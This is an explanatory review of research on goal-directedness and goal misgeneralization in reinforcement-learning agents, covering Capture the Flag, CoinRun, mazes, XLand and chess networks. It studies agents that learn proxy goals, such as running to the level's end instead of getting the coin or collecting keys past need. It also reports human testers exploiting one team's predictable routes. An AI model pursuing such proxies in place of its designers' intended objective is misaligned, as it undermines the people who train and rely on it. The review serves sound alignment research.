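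These results support the claim that the agents pursued a goal in the sense used here. One description, "get their flag home and protect ours", predicts what the agents did on new maps, in larger teams and with teammates unlike any they had met. A fixed routine would have failed in some of these conditions. But the tests never changed the objective, since every match had two flags, two bases and the same scoring rules.

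### Two testers and the agents' favorite routes

Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The testers played as a team, could talk to each other, and repeatedly faced the same two agents. In one test they played on a single complex map that the agents had never trained on.

After six hours, the testers could beat the agents consistently on that map. They had played exploratory games to learn which routes the agents preferred, drawn their own maps, and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. When the map changed every game, as in training, they found no strategy that worked reliably. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25% of these games, drew 6.3%, and lost the rest. IEEE Spectrum notes that DeepMind described the defeat on the fixed map in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper.

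The map was new to the agents, so their routes must have come from something more general than memorization, such as a tendency to take the shortest path between the two bases. This tendency helps them capture flags against opponents who know the map no better than they do, but it fails once an opponent learns to predict it.

The contest was also uneven because the testers learned from every game while the agents' networks stayed fixed. An agent that lost on a route in one match was no less likely to take it in the next. This mainly shows that the agents couldn't learn from one game to the next, whereas a person who kept using a losing route for six hours would make us doubt that they wanted to win. By the definitions used here, the agents' behavior is closer to a capability failure than to the pursuit of a wrong goal, because they were still trying to capture flags.

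Their short-sighted training may have made the problem worse, though. Suppose, for example, that a direct route to the flag takes 20 seconds there and back and succeeds 60% of the time, and a safer route takes three seconds longer. An agent maximizing flags over the whole match would make about two fewer trips than the usual 15 by taking the safer route, so it should switch if that route succeeded more than about 69% of the time. With the discount of 0.99 per step, a three-second delay shrinks the reward by 36%, so an agent trained that way should switch only if the safer route succeeded more than about 94% of the time. Such agents would tend to keep to fast, predictable routes even when a detour would help them win.

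The agents had a habit in how they pursued flags, which planning further ahead might have removed. An observer who saw only matches on changing maps would never have found it. The testers found it by keeping the map fixed and varying their own play, the reverse of what DeepMind did in training.

### What the training added and what the design added

Comparing DeepMind's variants can help separate the effect of the agent's design from the effect of other parts of its training. It can't show what varied maps contributed, because DeepMind trained all the variants on the same kinds of map.

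An ordinary agent of this type has one LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next, but the FTW agent had two. One updated at every step, and the other updated only once every 5 to 20 steps, or roughly once a second. The slow one predicted what the fast one would do next, and training penalized the fast one for straying from that prediction without good reason. This made the agent's actions more consistent over time. The agent also had an external memory where it could store information and look it up later.

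Jaderberg and colleagues tested several variants on "fetch", which is Capture the Flag without opponents. Two copies of the same agent had five minutes to bring home as many flags as they could on new indoor maps. None of these four agents had trained on fetch, and the scores are averages from 10,000 matches:

| Agent | Flags per match | What changed from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play, with Quake's points as reward | 9 | |
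| Population, with Quake's points as reward | 14 | Training: different partners and opponents, and evolved training settings |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 | Training: the weights on the 13 events |
| Full FTW agent | 37 | Architecture: the two-speed memory |

The two changes to training together added 14 flags, and the change of architecture added another 14. Each of the three changes multiplied the score by about 1.6. By this measure, design mattered a great deal, even though the maps were equally varied throughout.

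The first step doesn't isolate the effect of varied partners and opponents, because the population also allowed better agents to pass on their learning rates and other settings. Either could account for the five extra flags. The gain from each step may also depend on the order in which they were added, since DeepMind didn't test the two-speed memory with self-play or with Quake's points. Part of the last step's gain may come from the external memory, because the simpler agents used an ordinary LSTM.

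Fetch has no opponents, unlike every training match, so it could have exposed a dependence on them. An agent that spent its time guarding its base or looking for someone to tag would bring home few flags. The bots brought home only 14, whatever their skill level, while the full FTW agent brought one home every eight seconds.

DeepMind also trained two agents on fetch itself. The one with ordinary memory scored 30 flags, and the one with two-speed memory scored 44. This 14-flag gap matches the one between the two agents that had never played fetch, so the two-speed memory helped just as much in a familiar task as in an unfamiliar one. This suggests that it made the agents better at finding their way and coordinating, and did not specifically make their goal more robust. Jaderberg and colleagues attribute part of the gain to a way of coordinating in mazes that only the full agent learned.

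Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a cleaner comparison. They kept the FTW agent's training and all its other components and changed only the recurrent part of the network, where the memory sits. Then they measured how often the agents beat fairly strong bots on generated maps:

| Memory | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 50% |
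| Fast and slow parts, with no extra training terms | 62% |
| Fast and slow parts, with the extra training terms | Nearly 90% |

The extra training terms involve two additional policies, one limited to recent observations and the other to long-term memory plus the agent's latest actions and rewards. Training pushes both to agree with the main policy, which encourages the network to keep useful information in its long-term memory. Without these terms, a two-speed memory was only slightly better than an ordinary one.

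Stooke and colleagues show that changing an agent's design can turn an even contest into an easy win, even with the same maps and training method. But win rates, like MuZero's scores on Procgen, don't show which objective an agent pursues.

### Varied maps or varied partners?

No variant in DeepMind's comparison trained on a single map, so those results don't show how much the changing maps contributed to the agents' success with human teammates. Two later papers on cooperative games varied maps and partners separately.

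*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) begins with a simple game in which two agents on a grid earn a reward if they go to different green squares. If an agent trains on one layout with a copy of itself, the pair may settle on a convention, such as red going up and blue going down. A partner from another training run may have learned the opposite convention, in which case the two collide. Agents trained with a population of partners on one layout handled new partners better on that layout, but they failed when the researchers moved the starting points and the green squares.

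A third group trained only with copies of themselves, but on layouts that changed every game. With new partners on a layout they had never seen, these agents scored 0.931, where perfect play would score 0.955. They did better than agents that had trained with a population on that layout. A convention like "red goes up" is useless when the squares keep moving, so the agents had to learn to watch where the squares and their partner were.

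Jha and colleagues found a similar pattern in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. When playing with people, agents that had trained on many kitchens scored higher than agents that had trained with many partners in one kitchen. This suggests that DeepMind's random maps may have helped its agents cooperate with strangers as well as find their way around.

But varied maps aren't always enough. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a game where two players must meet on one of two goal squares, using every combination of familiar or new squares and familiar or new partners. Agents that had trained with fixed squares failed when the squares moved, even if they had trained with many partners. Agents that had trained with moving squares and copies of themselves handled new squares well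 but did worse with new partners. When both the squares and the partner were new, these agents scored about half as much as agents that had trained with varied squares and varied partners.

The difference between the two games may explain the disagreement. In the first, one agent is often closer to a given square, so the agents can use each layout to work out who should go where. In the second, a pair can still agree on an arbitrary rule for choosing between two squares, wherever the squares are. Training on varied maps removes only conventions that depend on the map, so training with varied partners is needed to remove the others.

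Zhang and colleagues also trained their best agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what its partner does. Without this training, the agent did clearly worse with new partners. They report that Jha's team had tried training a standard network on both varied maps and varied partners, without good results. With the prediction task, the combination worked, and the agent outscored every other method tested in Overcooked games with 73 human participants. Varied experience helped only when the agent could make use of it, as MuZero's results on Procgen also suggest.

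Both papers deal with pure cooperation, in which neither partner gains by exploiting the other's habits. In Capture the Flag, half the players on the map are opponents, who do gain by exploiting an agent's habits. An opponent who can predict an agent's route will ambush it along the way, so competition keeps producing new situations for the agent to learn from. But that pressure was limited by what the other agents could discover. Each training match lasted five minutes on a new map, so no opponent had the six hours on one map that the testers used to learn the agents' routes.

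## Does more varied training produce a more reliable goal?

Training on many maps removes habits that depend on one map, but an agent can keep any habit that works on every map it trains on. The same can be true of its goal. The clearest tests keep the network and the learning algorithm fixed and change only the training levels. Langosco and colleagues ran several such tests on modified Procgen games, usually training each agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps.

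### A coin that never moved

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of the level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved it to random places in new levels, the agent still got past the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

An agent that ignores the coin will still hit it fairly often, because the coin tends to lie in its path. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and compared their trained agent with a simple program that kept moving and jumping to the right. The agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, and the program collected it in 55.50%. The agent had trained for 200 million steps with a reward for coins, yet it did less than four percentage points better,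 and Armstrong and colleagues think that difference could have come just from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in view behind the agent.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels, or about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more. The network, the algorithm and the reward stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the change in the levels.

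Shah and colleagues found the same problem and the same remedy using a different learning algorithm and a network with memory. When the coin was always at the end of the level in training, their agent scored almost the same on new levels whether the coin was visible or invisible. Letting the coin appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere, including places far from where they had appeared in training.

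Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in only a small number of training levels, but placed it anywhere in the level. Shah and colleagues kept the coin near the end but moved it often. They placed it in steps of 10% of the level's length, so about two thirds of their training levels had the coin short of the end. In both cases, an agent that just ran to the end would have missed some coins in training.

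### Why the maze needed more variation

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese in the upper right corner. On new mazes with the cheese somewhere else, the agent went to the corner. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, and widened that region from size 1 to size 16. As it grew, the agents got better at finding cheese in random places, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

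Langosco and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, since the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese. A likely explanation is that the agent lost very little reward by following an imperfect guide. A mouse that heads for the upper right and looks around when it gets there will find the cheese in every training maze, often by the shortest route. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that runs past a coin can lose the whole reward. How much variation an agent needs may therefore depend on how much reward it loses when the proxy fails, as well as how often the proxy fails.

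### Variety of the wrong kind

The original CoinRun training was already very diverse by most standards. The agents trained on 100,000 different arrangements of platforms, enemies and pits, and they learned to cross levels they had never seen. But this variety couldn't teach them to pursue the coin itself, because the coin was at the end of every level.

Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent needs some variety in training before it can learn even a wrong goal. Without that variety, agents tend to memorize sequences of moves and fail when the level changes, which is a capability failure. Varied obstacles give the agent skills that carry over to new levels. For the agent to use those skills for the intended objective, training also has to vary the features that distinguish the objective from its proxies.

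Those features aren't always easy to spot. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. The researchers trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always around, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake. The map, the objects and the reward were the same for both agents, but only the longer episodes included times when shields were useless.

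Shah and colleagues point out that anticipating every such feature is hard because training always holds many features constant. They also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce a wrong goal, so the examples don't show how often training produces one by accident.

### What agents learn when training leaves the goal open

In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The researchers left out mazes where it had to pass through the red line to get to the gem. Calling this choice a mistake would be a little unfair, because "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" had earned the same reward in training. If the designers wanted the agent to go to lines, they needed to include lines of other colors in training.

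*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states a general lemma that if several goals fit the training environment equally well, the agent may learn one its designers didn't intend. The lemma doesn't predict which goal the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues suggest that agents tend to learn proxies that are simpler or occur more often than the real objective.

Keys are an example of a proxy that occurs more often. In another game, the agent opened chests for reward and needed a key for each one. It trained on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it made sense to collect every key. The researchers tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests. Before opening the last chest, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that the game displays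 in a corner to show what the player is carrying.

Different parts of one network can also learn different proxies. The CoinRun agent's value estimate was high near the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable to test whether the agent was trying to reach it. In all 114 cases where the agent got to the wall, it passed through and kept going right, even though its value estimate was highest just before the wall. So the agent's policy had learned to move right, not to reach the wall.

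In a more systematic study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach colored shapes in mazes. Twelve agents each learned to reach one object, such as a red cross. The researchers then trained copies of these agents on a second object. Finally, they gave every agent a choice between two objects, using 276 pairs and 100 mazes per pair. Many of the objects had colors or shapes the agents had never seen.

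Brown and Young tested whether each agent's choices fitted a single ranking. They gave each object a score s and assumed that an agent prefers A to B with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

Scores estimated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not rewarded consistent choices between objects, so this is good evidence that even narrowly trained agents can pursue something coherent in unfamiliar situations, though it may not be what the designers intended.

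Shape usually influenced these agents more than color, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred color to shape. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so we shouldn't draw a general rule from either.

Earlier training also affected what the agents learned later. In Brown and Young's model of this, an agent gives a weight to each feature, and training on an object raises the weights of its features until they add up to a fixed total. Here is a simplified example with invented numbers, in which the total is 2 and all features are equally easy to learn:

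| Training | Weight on red | Weight on cross | Weight on diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When the agent starts on the red diamond, it already gives red a weight of 1, so training adds only 1 more, split between red and diamond. The agent ends up half as interested in diamonds as it would have been without the earlier training, and it still goes for crosses. Brown and Young observed all of these effects in their real agents. Old preferences persisted, and shared features grew stronger and held back the learning of new ones.

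This raises the possibility that adding varied levels late in training won't remove a proxy the agent learned early, but the experiment doesn't show that, because these agents lost nothing in the second stage by still preferring crosses. The order of training also mattered less than one might expect, since a version of the model that left it out predicted the agents' choices nearly as well. Brown and Young used only one network design and trained each agent once.

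### Choosing levels by regret

If the designers knew which proxy to worry about, they could add levels where it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way to find such levels without knowing the proxy in advance. Their method uses regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here θ is a level, π is the agent's policy and V is the expected score. Ordinary training tries to raise the average score over a fixed set of levels. In minimax regret training, a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent then trains on those:

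$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[G(\pi;\theta)\big]$$

The adversary can choose any distribution of levels, Λ.

Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes. Ordinary training does little to correct this because the mouse rarely fails. But the mouse's regret is high in the other 1%, so the adversary will keep showing it those mazes until it learns to look for the cheese.

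An adversary that looked only for low scores wouldn't work as well, because it could choose mazes where walls surround the cheese. No policy can score there, so the mouse would learn nothing. The mouse's regret in such a maze is zero, so a regret-seeking adversary has no reason to choose it.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that goal misgeneralization can't occur if training comes close enough to achieving this objective. If the agent can see the whole level, a single policy can be optimal on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under any distribution the adversary could choose, including the distribution of situations the agent meets after training.

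To see how well this works in practice, the researchers built three small maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the proxy failed. Ordinary training needed quite a large share to produce the right goal:

| Game | Proxy | Share of separating levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | About 1% |
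| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The 2% that helped so much in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule. The researchers also made the dish easier to notice by listing its position six times in the agent's observation, so even the 1% figure depends on that choice.

The researchers tested two kinds of adversary. The simpler one keeps a collection of levels with high regret and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also randomly alters those levels to create similar ones. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of regret training produced the right goal when the proxy failed in 1% of levels, while ordinary training needed it to fail in 10%. ACCEL with an exact measure of regret produced the right goal in all three games, even when the proxy failed in only one level in 100,000.

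Exact regret can rarely be calculated because it requires knowing the best possible score on each level. The researchers could calculate that score for their small mazes. Their more realistic method estimated regret from the best score the agent had achieved on the level. This worked badly in Keys and Chests, where the separating levels had few chests and the agent rarely did well on them by luck. Its best score was therefore too low, so the estimated regret was small and the adversary failed to select the levels the agent needed to train on. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in this case.

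The adversary also has to be able to produce separating levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move walls but not move the cheese away from the corner. When the researchers let it move the cheese, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the wrong goal even if the original training set contained no separating levels. For a real system, someone still has to build a simulator in which the relevant features can vary.

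Finally, the method assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels it finds. Armstrong and colleagues tried to avoid that assumption in CoinRun. They let their agent explore 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without giving it any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these levels with the training levels and proposed two possible objectives, reaching the end and getting the coin. A person could then pick the right one by looking at a picture of each. After further training on the chosen objective, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of new levels, up from 59.13%. ACE still needed levels where the coin was not at the end, but one choice by a person replaced the reward in those levels. ACE is proprietary, which makes the result harder to check.

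### Which proxies could survive in a board game?

The rules of chess, shogi and Go determine the result of every training game, so AlphaZero receives a reward only for the result. That doesn't guarantee that it learns to pursue winning, because CoinRun agents also received a reward only for reaching the coin. What AlphaZero learns to pursue depends on whether something else coincided with winning in nearly all of its training games.

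In chess, the goal of having more pieces than the opponent probably couldn't survive training for long. Players with extra pieces often lose, and training on those games corrects a value estimate that counts only pieces. An opponent can also exploit this goal by offering a piece as bait. AlphaZero sometimes sacrifices pieces, which suggests that it learned to value them for what they contribute to winning.

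A proxy could survive training if the feature that separates it from winning never changed. In AlphaZero's Go training, White always received 7.5 points of compensation, so "finish no more than seven points behind on the board" matched winning for White in every game, just as reaching the end of the level matched reaching the coin. Giving checkmate also matched winning at chess. These proxies cause no trouble under the normal rules because they are equivalent to winning.

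Proxies that fail only in rare positions are more of a problem, because AlphaZero can meet such positions in ordinary games. A large advantage in pieces nearly always leads to a win, but not in positions such as the fortresses that AlphaZero misjudged. Suppose, for illustration, that one training position in 10,000 is a fortress that the network counts as a certain win but that ends in a draw. The squared error is 1 in each of these positions but adds only 0.0001 to the average, so training does little to correct it.

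Self-play doesn't solve this problem, because the opponent uses the same network as AlphaZero and misjudges the same positions. The opponent would gain by steering the game towards those positions, much as the adversary does in regret training, but it can't identify them. A regret-seeking adversary compares the agent's score with the best possible one, so it can, in principle, find mistakes that the agent's own evaluation misses. When researchers started half of AlphaZero's games from puzzles, they supplied by hand some of the positions that AlphaZero misjudged.

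Measuring regret exactly would be difficult in chess, because nobody knows the correct result of most positions. It would be possible in endgames with few pieces, where tablebases give the correct result. For other positions, researchers would have to rely on estimates, which could be wrong in the same positions as AlphaZero's.

Capture the Flag allowed more proxies, such as running to the base in the other team's color. DeepMind could have tested for this one by swapping the colors of the bases without moving the flags.

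### XLand, where the goal itself varies

The broadest training of this kind took place in XLand, a simulated 3D world with ramps, colored objects and up to three players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues varied the landscape, the other players and the goals (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021). A goal combines simple relations, such as holding an object, seeing a player or being near something. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The researchers estimate that about 200 such relations can form more than 10¹⁸ goals.

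The agent receives its goal as an input and earns a point for every step on which the goal is satisfied, up to 900 in a two-minute game. It can't observe these points while playing, so it has to judge from what it sees whether it has succeeded. Varying the goals also rules out many proxies, because an agent that always chased purple spheres would do badly whenever its goal involved something else.

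DeepMind tested the final agent on 11,746 tasks that it had kept out of training. The agent scored at least one point on 95% of them. People couldn't do the rest either, usually because the tasks required making another player hold something or stand on a particular floor. One point out of 900 is easy to get, but the agent also did well when compared with the best combination of agents trained so far, which is a stricter measure. Its median score was 112% of theirs, and it scored at least 82% of theirs on about nine tenths of the test.

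The researchers also wrote 42 tasks by hand, many of them unlike anything the agent was likely to meet in training. The agent satisfied its goal for an average of 585 of the 900 steps. These tasks included a version of Capture the Flag with cubes as flags. The agent had never played this version but could usually take the opponent's cube and find its way back to its base.

Some of the agent's behavior is hard to explain as a fixed habit. In one task, it could earn points by putting a black pyramid on an orange floor or near a yellow sphere. It started towards the floor with the pyramid, saw the sphere, and took the pyramid there instead. In another, it had to arrange three cubes so that the purple one was near both of the others but those two were not near each other. It moved them around for most of a minute, looking at the result each time, and stopped when it happened on a correct arrangement.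 It could recognize when it had satisfied the goal, though it didn't seem to understand the solution in advance.

The agent also failed in ways that show the limits of its planning. In one game based on rock, paper, scissors, each choice was a sphere of a different color. The opponent always wanted the yellow sphere, so the agent could have won points by holding the purple one. It never deliberately looked for the purple sphere. Instead, it took the yellow one from its opponent and tried to keep it, which earned points but meant fighting over it.

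Other habits persisted because they were useful across many tasks. Whatever its own goal, the agent tended to seek out other players to see what they were doing. It also became more likely to avoid conflict. The researchers tested this in a game where the agent could move either of two spheres, one of which the other player wanted. With more training, it more often chose the sphere the other player didn't want, even though this didn't necessarily earn it more points. An agent trained on an enormous range of tasks can still have general tendencies that its current goal doesn't require.

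XLand's agents differ from AlphaZero because the researchers told them what to pursue in each task. Their success shows that broad training can teach a network to follow goals that people give it, but it doesn't show which goal a network will learn when it trains on a single objective and must infer it from rewards. DeepMind continued the project in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), which studied agents that adapt to new tasks about as quickly as people do.

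A huge number of tasks was also not enough by itself. Most training tasks chosen without regard to the agent's ability were too hard or too easy to teach it anything. Stooke and colleagues therefore tested each proposed task by letting the agent and a player that moved at random try it ten times. They kept a task only if the agent usually did better than the random player but hadn't already mastered it. Without this selection, scores on the weakest tenth of tasks fell by about 65%. Scores fell by about 30% when they replaced a part of the network designed specifically for following goals with a simpler one.

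## How much depends on built-in search, memory and other design choices?

AlphaZero and MuZero search before every move because DeepMind programmed them to. If their play looks goal-directed because of this built-in search, a network that picks moves without searching should stop playing toward the objective in positions unlike those in its training. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained such a network and tested it on boards excluded from its training.

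### A network that copies Stockfish

Their network is a transformer, the type of network used in modern language models, with about 270 million adjustable numbers. It takes a chess position as a line of text and outputs a move. It trained on about 525 million positions from online games, each labeled with the move that Stockfish 16 judged best. It doesn't search, it never receives a reward, and nothing prevents it from outputting an illegal move.

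Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as boards with three white queens. They then tested the network on boards of this kind and on stranger ones:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of board | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
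| Familiar positions from games | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Boards crowded with knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The transformer solved puzzles almost as often on unfamiliar boards as on familiar ones, playing the entire solution correctly in 54.7% of unfamiliar puzzles and 58.8% of familiar ones. A table of memorized positions would not have included any of the unfamiliar boards. But a board with an extra queen can contain the same tactic as an ordinary board, so these puzzles may have required little that was new.

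The crowded boards were a much harder test. Each had two kings, two to four white rooks and up to 15 white knights in random places, with White to move. The transformer matched Stockfish's first choice only 2% of the time. It could still have been playing for a win, because White is so far ahead that many different moves should win. AlphaZero-style programs also choose among winning moves in ways that look aimless.

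The top-ten figure is more damaging. A board with nine knights and three rooks has roughly 70 legal moves, so a random move would be among the top ten about 14% of the time, and the transformer did no better. The researchers would have to play these positions out to the end to learn whether the transformer could still win.

### Shuffled pieces

Chess960 keeps the aim of chess but shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. Mészáros and colleagues ran tournaments between the transformer and five weakened versions of Stockfish, with 100 games per pair. They did the same for standard chess and for Horde, a variant that changes the objective. These are the shares of points that each player scored:

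| Player | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, level 4 | 75% | 79% | 88% |
| Stockfish, level 3 | 64% | 71% | 76% |
| Stockfish, level 2 | 46% | 52% | 51% |
| Stockfish, level 1 | 34% | 39% | 44% |
| Stockfish, level 0 | 19% | 23% | 27% |
| Transformer | 61% | 36% | 15% |

(The opponents in Horde were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a relative of Stockfish that supports chess variants.)

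The transformer fell from third of six in standard chess to fifth in Chess960. The objective was the same, so this looks like a loss of skill rather than a change of goal. Stockfish searches for good positions from any starting arrangement, while the transformer had learned which moves suit positions that arise from just one. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides before each Chess960 game, so the transformer's difficulty was not limited to the opening.

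The difference was small on Lichess, where the transformer played people as well as programs. Its rating was higher than that of 48.5% of players in fast standard chess and 42.9% in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also rely on memorized openings and familiar patterns, so they too play worse when the starting pieces are shuffled.

### Thirty-six pawns and no king

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black must capture every white pawn instead. Ordinary Stockfish can't play this game, because its programmers built the usual objective into it. The transformer outputs a move for any board, and about 96% of its moves in Horde were legal, but it still came last.

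Mészáros and colleagues write that the transformer won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. They take this as a sign that it had learned that capturing pieces is good, and that it played better as Black, with a new goal, than as White, with 36 pawns and the usual goal. But their results table shows that it lost 205 of its 250 games as Black, and no Horde game in the tournament was drawn, so it must have won 45. The 76 is its total for both colors, which also fits its score of 15%.

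Black was also the easier side to play. In total, the table shows Black winning 58% of the tournament's Horde games. Each version of Fairy-Stockfish won at least 23 more games as Black than as White, and the weakest won 53 more, while the transformer won only 14 more. So the transformer's results as Black are poor evidence that it adapted to a new objective.

Even the 45 wins don't show that the transformer was trying to capture every pawn. Taking an undefended piece is usually a good move in ordinary chess, so the transformer would have learned to do it from Stockfish's moves. That habit also helps Black achieve its new objective in Horde. A better test would use positions where Black can take a pawn but must do something else to win, such as stopping another pawn from promoting.

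Stockfish and the transformer fail in different ways because Stockfish has a programmed objective and the transformer has learned tendencies. Stockfish's objective still worked in Chess960 but was useless in Horde. Programmers can replace that objective, as they did in Fairy-Stockfish, which then searches for ways to achieve the new one. The transformer has no separate objective to replace. It keeps playing when the objective changes, but this doesn't show that it pursues a goal, because a program with only habits would keep playing too.

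### Why a copier is an imperfect comparison

A reinforcement learner learns from the results of its own moves, whereas the transformer learned only what Stockfish would do, mostly in positions that other players had reached. If the transformer makes a mistake that Stockfish would never make, it may reach a position for which its training gives little guidance. Its failures therefore don't show that an agent trained on wins and losses would fail in the same way without search.

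Its successes are equally hard to interpret. Stockfish pursues checkmate, so a system that copies Stockfish's moves well will appear to do so too, at least in positions similar enough to those in which it learned to copy them.

The transformer also receives only the current board, so it can't detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. It drew 41% of its fast standard games on Lichess. It lacked the memory it needed to avoid those draws, but an observer might conclude that it didn't care about winning.

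The comparison still has some value because AlphaZero's policy also copies a search, although the results of its own games help guide that search.

### Look-ahead that nobody programmed

A network without a programmed search might still learn to look ahead internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for this in Leela Chess Zero's policy network, which they studied without its usual tree search. This network had also learned by copying, in its case from searches guided by an earlier Leela network.

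The researchers collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves and a weaker network doesn't. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, which looks bad unless a player sees that a black pawn will take the knight and White's rook will then deliver mate on h4.

To test whether the network was using the third move, the researchers changed the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that the solution no longer worked. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its internal activity for a single square with the activity from the changed board. If that square holds information the network needs, it should become less confident in the right move. They measured the loss of confidence as a drop in log odds:

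$$\text{drop} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}$$

Replacing the tenth-layer activity on the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Replacing it on the most important of the other squares, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55.

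Jenner and colleagues also found a part of the network that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number there to zero caused a drop of more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. They also trained a probe, a simple program that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity. It identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a network with random weights.

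These results show that look-ahead can develop without anyone programming it, but the researchers chose puzzles where it was likely to appear and didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. When two lines were promising, disturbing the squares needed for one often made the network choose the other. The probes also found traces of the fifth move and, faintly, the seventh.

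However, Cruz found that the look-ahead depended strongly on the type of position. The part of the network that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent recaptured on the square where the first move landed, and much less in other puzzles. Leela's learned look-ahead seems to be a set of more specialized skills than AlphaZero's programmed search, which follows the same procedure in every position.

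### When habit overrules look-ahead

Leela's network sometimes finds the right move in an earlier layer but plays a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would choose if its processing stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer favored the solution but the final output didn't. In these puzzles, the usual signs of look-ahead were still present, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79% accuracy.

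In 87.3% of these puzzles, the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network played a quiet move instead. The researchers think a learned preference for safe play overrode the look-ahead. When they altered the network's activity to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

This doesn't quite prove that caution caused the mistakes. Puzzles often reward aggression, so making a network more aggressive should help it solve them whatever the cause of its mistakes. With the same change, the network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the change did more than recover lost solutions. However, changes related to safety helped more than random changes of the same size.

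The network's choice of move was also inconsistent with its estimate of the chance of winning. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, it estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. The CoinRun agent's policy was similarly inconsistent with its value estimate.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether training would have taught the network the wrong move. They ran Leela's training search on the puzzles, and its most visited move was correct in 99.4% of them. So if these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. They probably hadn't appeared, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. Restoring the programmed search fixed the problem, given enough simulations.

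By the definitions used here, safe play could count as a proxy that overrides the objective in these positions. Programmed search can override such a habit from outside the network, but learned look-ahead is part of the same network as the habit, and sometimes the habit determines the move instead.

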